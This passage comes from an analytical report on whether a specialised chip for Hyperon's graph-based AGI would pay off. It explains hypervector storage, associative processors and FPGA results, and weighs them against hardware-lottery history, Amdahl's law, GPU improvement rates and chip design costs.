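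The breadth-first half of the chip would compete with GPUs, which already do this kind of search well on stable graphs. The depth-first half looks more distinctive. Its speed depends mostly on how long each fetch takes, and Goertzel and colleagues say the chip would contain its own Atomspace. If a fetch from memory on the chip takes 5 nanoseconds instead of 100, a chain of 1,000 steps runs 20 times faster. But a CPU gets much of the same benefit when a graph fits in its caches, so to beat a CPU, the chip would need to hold more than a cache does or do more work with each fetch.

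The difficulty is fitting the graph into the chip's memory. Graphcore's second-generation processor has an unusually large memory for a chip of ordinary size, but it holds only about 900 million bytes, enough for nine million atoms at 100 bytes each. Hyperon's developers have tested a version of the Atomspace with 300 million atoms, spread over five servers, and MORK's developers want a billion. The proposed chip would therefore hold only the part of the graph in current use, and its speed would depend on how often a search left that part. Goertzel and colleagues also warn that hardware constraints might restrict the kinds of query the chip could run.

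### How a hypervector stores a fact

A hypervector chip avoids scattered fetches in another way. It represents a structure as one long list of numbers, which a machine can read in order and process with simple arithmetic. Each symbol starts as a random list of 1s and −1s, and the method needs three operations:

- **Binding** multiplies two vectors element by element. The result resembles neither of them.
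- **Bundling** adds vectors element by element. The sum resembles each of them.
- **Comparison** multiplies two vectors element by element and averages the results. Identical vectors score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

To store "Ann gave Bob a book", the software creates vectors for three roles (giver, receiver and gift) and for Ann, Bob and the book. It binds each role to whoever or whatever fills it, then adds the three results. To find who gave the book, it multiplies the sum by the giver vector. Multiplying by 1 or −1 a second time undoes the first multiplication, so this leaves Ann's vector plus some noise from the other two pairs. The table shows the arithmetic with vectors of eight elements.

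| Vector | Elements |
|---|---|
| Giver | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Receiver | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Gift | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Ann | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Bob | −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Book | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Giver × Ann | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Receiver × Bob | −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Gift × book | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
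| Stored fact (sum of the three pairs) | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −3, 1, 1 |
| Stored fact × giver | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 3, 1, −1 |

The last row scores 1 against Ann, −0.5 against Bob and 0 against the book, so the answer is Ann. Vectors this short would often give wrong answers, but two random vectors of 10,000 elements nearly always score within 0.03 of zero. Overmann explains that the number of nearly unrelated vectors grows exponentially with their length, which lets a system represent millions of concepts without confusing them. Long vectors also tolerate damage. If a fault flips the sign of 500 of the 10,000 elements, the vector still scores 0.9 against the original.

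The stored fact is the same length as the vector for a single symbol, so the software can bind it into a larger structure, such as "Carol doubts that Ann gave Bob a book". Hypervectors therefore suit metagraphs well. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes a more ambitious use from 2015, in which Eric Weiss, then a student, represented all the objects in a complex image with one vector.

### The price is noise

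Every pair in the sum adds noise when the software retrieves any other pair. The score of a wrong answer is typically off from zero by about:

**typical error = √(number of bound pairs ÷ length of the vector)**

The right answer still scores about 1 on average. But in a system with a million symbols, any of the nearly one million wrong answers could score high by chance. The table uses vectors of 10,000 elements.

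| Bound pairs in one vector | Typical error | Highest of a million wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With 100 pairs, the right answer is almost certain to win. With 1,000, some wrong answer usually beats it.

Facts that use the same roles also get mixed up. If the software adds "Carol gave Dan a pen" to the vector, asking for the giver returns both Ann and Carol, and nothing shows who gave the book. The software can prevent this by binding each fact to its own label before adding it, but then it needs that label to retrieve the fact.

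This kind of storage also doesn't save memory. A vector with 100 pairs holds about 33 facts like the one about the book. At one byte per element, that is 300 bytes per fact, whereas an ordinary graph could store the fact as four addresses in 32 bytes. Keeping only the sign of each element reduces the vector's storage to about 38 bytes per fact, with somewhat more noise. Hypervectors are attractive for hardware because they make memory access regular, even if they take up more space.

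Representing order also takes extra work, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Binding `knows`, `Ann` and `Bob` together therefore doesn't show who knows whom. The usual remedy is permutation, which rearranges a vector's elements to mark its position. Chung, Oh and colleagues (2026) say in *Scalable Symbolic Reasoning with Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations and Vector-Space Acceleration* that these permutations use a lot of computing resources. They favour binding by matrix multiplication, which does depend on order but is again the operation that GPUs do best.

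The greatest difficulty for Hyperon may be that hypervectors find the closest match, while a MeTTa query requires exact matches. A practical system could use hypervectors to find candidates and check them against the original expressions, as long as the first stage seldom missed a real match. The checking would still involve ordinary graph work.

### What has happened since the announcement

SingularityNET (2023) announced the partnership on its Telegram channel in late April or early May 2023, after a live event on April 24 and before its roundup of April's news. The graph chip did not exist yet. Information Age's *AGI hardware in progress to speed up development of artificial general intelligence* refers to what would happen "once created". In September, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the chip was still in the early stages of development, which seems to be the last public report of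 its progress.

The state of the hypervector chip in 2023 is less clear. Both trade-press reports call it "pre-existing", but neither gives its speed, memory or power use. It may have been only a design, or a chip built for a narrow range of jobs. Ibrahim, Kim and Rabaey, in *Efficient Design of a Hyperdimensional Processing Unit for Multi-Layer Cognition*, describe their design at Berkeley as the first general-purpose processor for hypervectors, and say that earlier processors mostly classified patterns.

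Simuli's chief executive, Rachel St. Clair, founded the company with Goertzel in August 2021, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rachel Aileen StClair*. Simuli's praise for Hyperon is therefore not independent and adds little evidence beyond Goertzel's own praise.

Simuli still exists but now emphasizes hyperdimensional computing. Machine Minds' *Computing in Compressed Form*, the notes to a podcast with St. Clair, describes this as the company's core technology, used to process data and train models. LA Weekly's *Rachel St. Clair and Simuli Combine Human Mind with Hyperdimensional Computing*, a promotional profile, says Simuli's "hyperdimensional AI" is due for full release in 2027 and would compress data and compute directly on the compressed form. Neither mentions the AGI board. The profile calls the compression "lossless" but includes no measurements. Ordinary bundling loses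 information as a vector fills up, so Simuli would need to use a different method or keep each vector well below its limit.

SingularityNET has continued to develop Hyperon and has looked elsewhere for chips. In November 2025, the ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, released Hyperon Alpha 1 for outside developers. SingularityNET has agreed on a three-phase plan with Tenstorrent, one of the suppliers for its container supercomputer. They would first run SingularityNET's software on Tenstorrent's existing chips, then try those chips in robots and other devices, and only in the last phase design "AGI-optimized" chips together. Goertzel praised how Tenstorrent combines features of CPUs and GPUs, which is a different approach from building graph searches into circuits. The announcement does not mention Simuli.

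"AGI-optimized" has no agreed technical meaning, and the label mostly reflects each designer's theory of intelligence. *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James, 2020) takes the human brain as the benchmark for an AGI chip and surveys circuits that imitate neurons and synapses. Some of these are made from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Goertzel's graph chip has little in common with these circuits.

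### From MeTTa to a chip that searches its own memory

Goertzel has described another way to run Hyperon on unusual hardware, using a chip that another company already makes. On The Jim Rutt Show in early 2024, he explained it as a chain of translations:

1. A programmer writes a program in MeTTa.
2. A tool by the computer scientist Greg Meredith, who developed Rholang, translates it into that language.
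3. Another program turns the Rholang into operations on hypervectors.
4. An associative processing unit (APU) from GSI Technology carries out these operations.

An associative memory takes some content and returns the locations that hold it, whereas ordinary memory looks up data by address. GSI Technology says its APU finds data by content and processes it inside the memory array, without sending it to a separate processor. The chip, called Gemini, has two million processors that each handle one bit at a time, according to GSI Technology's *An Associative Processing Structure Challenges von Neumann Architecture* (2020).

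A chip of this kind could search two million 16-bit entries by assigning one processor to each. The chip would send the query to all the processors one bit at a time, and a processor would drop out if its entry had a different bit. After 16 steps, only the matching entries would remain. The search would take the same number of steps for two entries as for two million.

Hypervectors suit such a chip because their elements are independent. If each processor held one element of an 8,192-element vector, the chip could bind about 240 pairs of vectors at once. Comparing vectors would take longer, because the chip would have to add up results from thousands of processors. GSI Technology says the APU is efficient for simple computations on large amounts of data, while CPUs are better for complex computations on small amounts. Finding likely matches for a MeTTa query is the first kind of work, but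 checking that all the blanks have consistent values is closer to the second.

Goertzel compared this to the way neural networks run on GPUs through matrix libraries, with hypervector operations in place of matrix multiplication and the APU in place of the GPU.

The comparison is imperfect because a neural network layer is already mostly matrix multiplication, so the library does not have to approximate anything, whereas turning exact symbolic matching into hypervector operations introduces noise. The extra checking this requires might use up much of the time saved.

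Goertzel told Rutt that prototypes were running on GSI's hardware but admitted, "I can't train the transformer on that yet". His team still had to solve problems with fitting hypervectors to the chip, and he thought the full chain could be ready in a year. He gave no speeds for the prototypes, so they show only that at least part of the translation worked.

### Measured results from related hardware

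Other groups have measured hypervector hardware on real graph problems. Two of them used FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, which let a small team test a design without paying a factory to make a new chip.

*HDReason* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts missing links in a knowledge graph, such as where the actress Anne Hathaway was born. The system binds each of a node's neighbours to the relation that connects them and adds up the results to make a memory vector for the node. To answer a query, it combines the subject's memory vector with the relation and scores every node in the graph as a possible answer. It learns which links are likely by adjusting the vectors during training. Its answers are statistical guesses, whereas PLN would derive an answer from stated premises.

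Tahmasivand, Poursiami and colleagues (2026), in *VeSGA*, built an accelerator that sorts whole graphs, such as molecules, into categories:

1. It gives each node a vector of 8,192 bits, chosen according to how well connected the node is.
2. Each node takes a majority vote, bit by bit, between its own starting vector and its neighbours' current vectors. It does this three times.
3. The accelerator combines the nodes' vectors into one for the whole graph.
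4. Software compares this with the average vector for each category and picks the closest.

| System | Baseline | Speed advantage | Energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDReason | RTX 4090 GPU | 10.6 times | 65 times |
| HDReason | HP-GNN, an FPGA system for training graph neural networks | 4.2 times | 3.4 times |
| VeSGA | RTX 3090 GPU, including data transfer | 3 to 20 times | 1,700 to 3,900 times |
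| VeSGA | HyperX, an earlier hypervector design on the same FPGA board | 6 to 42 times | 1.4 to 8 times (estimated) |

These results are much better than the AGI board's, and the comparisons with GPUs are reasonably fair. Tahmasivand and colleagues gave the GPU large batches of graphs, so its worse results were not merely due to the time small jobs take to start. However, the GPU ran a version of the program written with PyTorch, a general-purpose library, and hand-tuned code might reduce the gap.

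VeSGA's energy figures exclude the power each machine uses when idle, which is 12.7 watts for the FPGA board. On MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules, counting that power adds about 48 microjoules per graph to the few microjoules VeSGA otherwise needs. The GPU needs 20,400 microjoules per graph even without counting its idle power, so VeSGA still uses several hundred times less energy.

The tests also support the claim that hypervectors tolerate errors. In a simulation, flipping a tenth of the bits at random changed VeSGA's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. On the real board, lowering the voltage by 23% halved the energy the main circuits used per graph without causing any errors.

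VeSGA was fast but not highly accurate. It was right about 85% of the time on MUTAG but only 23% of the time when sorting enzymes into six categories, where guessing would score about 17%. It uses only the pattern of links and ignores what the nodes are, which makes the task harder. The same limitation would rule it out for most reasoning, since "Ann gave Bob a book" and "Bob gave Ann a book" have the same pattern.

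Both tasks are also very small compared with what Hyperon would have to do. Common test graphs for predicting missing links have roughly 15,000 to 120,000 items. VeSGA's graphs typically have 15 to 300 nodes, and the largest has 5,748, about one fifty-thousandth of the 300 million atoms in the Atomspace test. VeSGA allows at most 30 incoming links per node, far fewer than an atom such as `Human` would need. It also only assigns each graph a category, while a Hyperon program has to produce new expressions, add them to the store and search again.

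## Why do specialised chips often lose to general ones?

The AGI board is one of many chips that engineers have proposed for a single approach to AI. Most have failed commercially, either because too few customers had the kind of work the chip was designed for or because general-purpose processors caught up before the chip earned back its cost. Google's TPU, the main exception, sped up work that Google was already doing on an enormous scale.

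### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) calls part of this problem the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but computers were still too slow at it. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in unlabeled video frames. A year later, a group at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs. Hooker also gives the newer example of capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs, because many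 of their steps are not matrix multiplications.

All this supports Goertzel's complaint that graph-based AI never got a fair test, but it also explains why a chip for graph-based AI is hard to sell. Companies buy chips for the programs they already run, and those programs suit GPUs. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, calls an unconventional idea "at best a high-risk long shot" on modern chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the lottery's effect on research as "double-edged", since concentrating on what runs well today also speeds up progress.

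The hardware lottery can't show that a neglected idea is good, though. Someone still has to pay for a fair test.

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, explain that early CPU sales paid for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. Specialised chips seldom sold well enough to start that cycle. They say specialised hardware most helps work that can run in parallel, follows a regular pattern, does a lot of computing per memory access and tolerates low precision. Matrix arithmetic has all four features, but searching a metagraph has only parallelism, and only when many searches run at once.

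### Symbolic AI once had its own computers

Symbolic AI, the tradition that Hyperon's graphs and rules come from, was an early winner of the hardware lottery. Hooker points out that Lisp and Prolog, then the main programming languages of AI research, suited symbolic methods and were awkward for neural networks.

In the 1970s, MIT's AI laboratory built computers specifically to run Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold them in the 1980s. A Lisp program often has to check whether a stored item is a number, a list or something else. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for this, but a Lisp machine stored a label with each item and checked it while operating on the item. By about 1987, ordinary workstations with good Lisp compilers ran many of the same programs about as well for much less money. Workstation makers could spread the cost of developing faster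 processors over a far larger market. Demand for commercial AI was also falling. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

Symbolic AI was tried on hardware designed for it, the Lisp machine. But a Lisp machine had one main processor and a few million bytes of memory, so the trial did not test parallel search through an enormous graph.

Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, his parallel computer for searching semantic networks. Many of the company's customers turned out to be scientists who wanted to run simulations, so the second model added circuits for floating-point arithmetic. The company also relied on money from DARPA, and Hooker reports that it went bankrupt after that funding ran out.

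### Graphcore and Google's TPU

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, made a chip with more than 1,000 independent cores. In 2019 its chief executive, Nigel Toon, predicted revenue of $1 billion in 2024, according to Turing Post. In 2022 the company had sales of $2.7 million and lost $205 million before tax, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for a reported $400 million to $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million Graphcore had raised.

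Graphcore's chip was fast but had little on-chip memory. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* gives its peak speed as 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100. It could read its on-chip memory at 47.5 trillion bytes per second, about 23 times the A100's memory bandwidth, but that memory held only 900 million bytes. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 billion bytes, so storing them on-chip would have required roughly 390 Graphcore processors, while five of the larger-memory A100s could hold them. Graphcore's systems could also use external memory, but it was much slower.

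Toon blamed a lack of investment. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* (2024) reports that the venture-capital firm Sequoia wrote down its stake in Graphcore in 2023, which put off other investors. A researcher who had worked with Graphcore told Turing Post that the company's chip was better than Nvidia's in certain cases, and that Nvidia's main advantage was software. A chip with few users gets little software, which makes it harder to attract more users.

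Google had customers for its specialised chip, the TPU, before it built one. In 2013 it estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks behind it would double the computing its data centers needed. The first TPU was running within about two years. Google could write the software itself, and it didn't have to persuade anyone else to buy the chip.

TPUs are now second only to Nvidia's GPUs in the number of AI chips shipped, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. By Epoch AI's figures, the sixth-generation TPU offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. However, those figures compare what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs with what other companies pay Nvidia for GPUs, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Part of the TPU's advantage therefore comes from avoiding that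 margin rather than from a better design.

### Who sells non-GPU chips in 2026?

Nvidia still accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but two other designs have done well.

Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with a large amount of memory next to its cores. Cerebras (2026) announced a deal with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion and raised $6.4 billion when it listed on the stock market. Its core revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). The company had a $26 billion order backlog and had just signed Microsoft as a customer. But it still made a loss, and OpenAI accounts for much of the backlog.

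Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in fast on-chip memory, licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, and its chief executive and team agreed to move there. *Nvidia's Groq deal* (Constellation Research, 2025) cites a CNBC report that put the price at $20 billion. By August 2026, the Groq 3 LPX was in full production as an addition to Nvidia's own GPU systems (Nvidia, 2026). In one test, the LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion weights. A cloud company that plans to offer it says customers can keep using the same programming interface.

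Both companies sell faster answers from language models, which millions of people already use, so their customers don't have to adopt a new kind of AI.

Chips made for neural networks might still be useful for a graph-based AGI system such as Hyperon. Thompson and Spanuth expect many users of specialised chips to redesign their algorithms for hardware that someone else paid to develop, as neural-network researchers did with GPUs. Cerebras's third-generation processor has 44 billion bytes of on-chip memory, enough for 440 million atoms at 100 bytes each. Hyperon's developers used 300 million in their test. The memory is divided among about 900,000 small cores, much as in Hillis's Connection Machine. Using the processor this way would require new graph software but not a new chip.

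### The rest of the program still takes time

Even a very fast chip can do little for a program that spends much of its time on other work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − share) + share ÷ chip's speedup]**

The share is the fraction of the original running time that the chip can speed up. Suppose pattern matching takes 70% of the time and a chip does it 100 times as fast. A job that took 100 seconds now takes 30.7 seconds, with 0.7 seconds for pattern matching and 30 for everything else, so the whole system is only about 3.3 times as fast.

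The 100-fold figure is optimistic, since the median estimate for PIUMA was 29-fold and UPMEM's measured gain on breadth-first search was 2.6-fold. The table shows how each gain would affect a whole system.

| Share of time spent on pattern matching | Chip 2.6 times as fast | Chip 29 times as fast | Chip 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
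| 99% | 2.6 | 23 | 50 |

When a specialised chip handles work that took 70% of a program's running time, speeding up that work 100-fold instead of 29-fold raises the program's overall speedup only from 3.1 to 3.3. Keeping the 29-fold chip and doubling the speed of the rest of the program would raise it to 5.7.

Astronomers at the University of Tokyo built a chip that avoided this problem. Their GRAPE machines, described in *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*, simulated the movement of stars under gravity. In a simulation of 1,000 stars, every star pulls on the 999 others at each step, so calculating these forces takes almost all the time. GRAPE calculated only these forces, and an ordinary workstation did the rest. The paper reports that the first general-purpose computer with similar performance was ASCI Red, which had 9,000 processors and cost about $50 million.

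GRAPE's designers also knew that the law of gravity would not change before their chip was ready, whereas AI algorithms may change while designers are still developing a chip for them.

### GPUs improve while engineers design the chip

Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years. Suppose a specialised chip will be ten times as good as the GPUs available when its design starts, and GPUs improve 1.4-fold per year. After three years, GPUs are 2.7 times as good, so the specialised chip is only 3.6 times as good as the new ones.

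Epoch AI's data gives a slightly faster rate, with AI chip performance per dollar rising about 49% per year since 2023 (likely range 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that figure in November 2026. The improvement was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. For graph searches, the growth of memory bandwidth from Nvidia's H100 to Rubin is a better guide.

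| What improves | Growth per year | What remains of a tenfold lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 1.4-fold | 3.6 |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 3.0 |
| Likely range for that estimate | 1.36- to 1.66-fold | 4.0 to 2.2 |
| Performance per dollar since the early 2010s | 1.32-fold | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU, 2022–2026 | 1.6-fold | 2.4 |

The last row overstates the loss somewhat, because newer GPUs also cost more.

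A chip also has to stay useful for about three years after it arrives. If GPUs improve by 49% per year, they would be 11 times as good after six years, slightly better than the special chip, so its maker would need to pay for a second version by then.

The two effects combine. If a chip's speed advantage at pattern matching has shrunk from tenfold to threefold by the time the chip arrives, and pattern matching takes 70% of the running time, the whole system runs only 1.9 times as fast as it would on new GPUs.

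### What does a chip cost?

Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of making a specialised chip with leading technology at about $80 million in 2018, or $30 million with an older manufacturing process. Hooker gives the same range.

Estimates for the most advanced chips are much higher. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for about $314 million of that, and verification (checking that the design works before the factory makes it) for about $154 million.

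But these headline figures are probably too high for most projects. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* notes that IBS put the cost of a 14- or 16-nanometre chip at about $310 million and later lowered it to $106 million. A similar reduction would bring its 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to about $280 million. Real projects reuse a lot of earlier work, and a chip that repeats one simple block many times is easier to design than one that combines many different parts. The networking-chip start-up Innovium spent about $150 million to produce its first chip.

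A graph chip with thousands of identical cores would benefit from this repetition. An older manufacturing process would also be a reasonable choice, because memory limits graph searches more than transistor speed does. Even so, a design cost of $30 million is more than half of the $53 million that SingularityNET announced for its entire supercomputer plan. If the company made 1,000 chips, design would cost $30,000 per chip before manufacturing, about as much as an H100 sold for.

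Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a developer has to sell before specialising pays. For a specialised chip that is 100 times as fast as a general one, the number is about 15,000 if general processors improve by 8% per year, as CPUs did from 2008 to 2013, and about 83,000 if they improve by 48% per year. GPUs have recently improved at almost exactly the faster rate, so 83,000 is the better guide for a chip that competes with them. For comparison, $53 million would buy about one-fiftieth as many H100s.

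### Cheaper ways to test the idea

Before paying for a chip, developers can measure how much of Hyperon's running time goes to pattern matching. This is the cheapest way to learn more, since it requires only existing computers.

Engineers can test the circuit itself on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip used to test HDReason and VeSGA. Cloud companies rent FPGAs for a few dollars an hour, and engineers can change the design in hours or days instead of waiting months for a factory. However, programming FPGAs takes skills that most AI researchers lack. A circuit typically runs several times slower on an FPGA than on a chip made for it, so if the FPGA beats a GPU at MeTTa queries, a finished chip would probably do better still.

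Software can also come before hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and tools for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make it. MeTTa programs that people already depended on would be a better reason to build a graph chip than a theory of intelligence would.

### Has AI made chips cheaper to design?

AI has made it much cheaper to write specialised software. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) tested this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The study divided a large collection of formulas into 189 families, such as puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard. For each family, an AI agent saw 80% of the formulas and wrote a solver from scratch, which was then tested on the rest.

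The specialised solvers were on average five times as fast as the best general ones, including the time needed to check their answers. Some did not use the usual methods at all. The rook solver, for example, detects that there are more rooks than rows to put them in. Each solver took about an hour and a half to create and cost $37. The cost of the cheapest chip in Thompson and Spanuth's range would pay for about 800,000 solvers.

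This kind of search is closer to what Hyperon does than matrix arithmetic is, so AI agents might also write fast pattern matchers for particular kinds of query. Checking that a match fits its template is easy, but checking that the program has found every match is harder. Faster software on ordinary processors would make it harder for a graph chip to outperform them, unless the chip could use the same techniques.

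There is less evidence for chips themselves. Google says it has used AI to arrange the circuits in several generations of TPUs. Semiconductor Engineering reports that AI tools let engineers explore more designs but move some of the cost from staff to computing. In September 2026, Green and colleagues still called it "*extremely* expensive" to produce a new chip.

In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, the investor Christian Keil (2026) tests leading AI models by asking them to help build an interactive desk lamp. He concludes that they can already design circuit boards and choose parts but are not quite ready for serious hardware engineering. His examples are products assembled from parts, but his main point also applies to chips. Even a perfect design has to be manufactured, and mistakes that appear only in the finished object take time and money to fix.

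AI will probably reduce the cost of software and verification first, because agents already write and test code well. If AI halved those two costs in the IBS estimate, the 2-nanometre chip would still cost about $490 million to design. Manufacturing would take just as long.

### When would an AGI chip be worth building?

An AGI-specific chip would be a reasonable investment if its developers could show most of the following:

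- **Faster searching makes the AI more capable.** Running the same system on more machines would test this.
- **One operation takes nearly all the running time.** For a 29-fold chip to make the whole system ten times as fast, the share has to be about 93%.
- **That operation will stay the same for about six years.** Hyperon's developers are still rewriting its engine, so it may be too early to fix the design in silicon.
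- **The chip has a large lead over GPUs, not only over CPUs.** At recent rates of improvement, it would have to start about 33 times ahead to be three times ahead after six years. The rough comparison of PIUMA with the B200 suggested a lead of about twofold per watt.
- **Enough people will buy it.** Fraud detection, recommendations and other graph work could supply customers that AGI research can't.

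A government or a wealthy donor could drop the last condition and pay for a chip as a research project, as DARPA did with PIUMA. That would give graph-based AI a fairer test, though a company that relies on such funding can go bankrupt when it ends, as Thinking Machines did.
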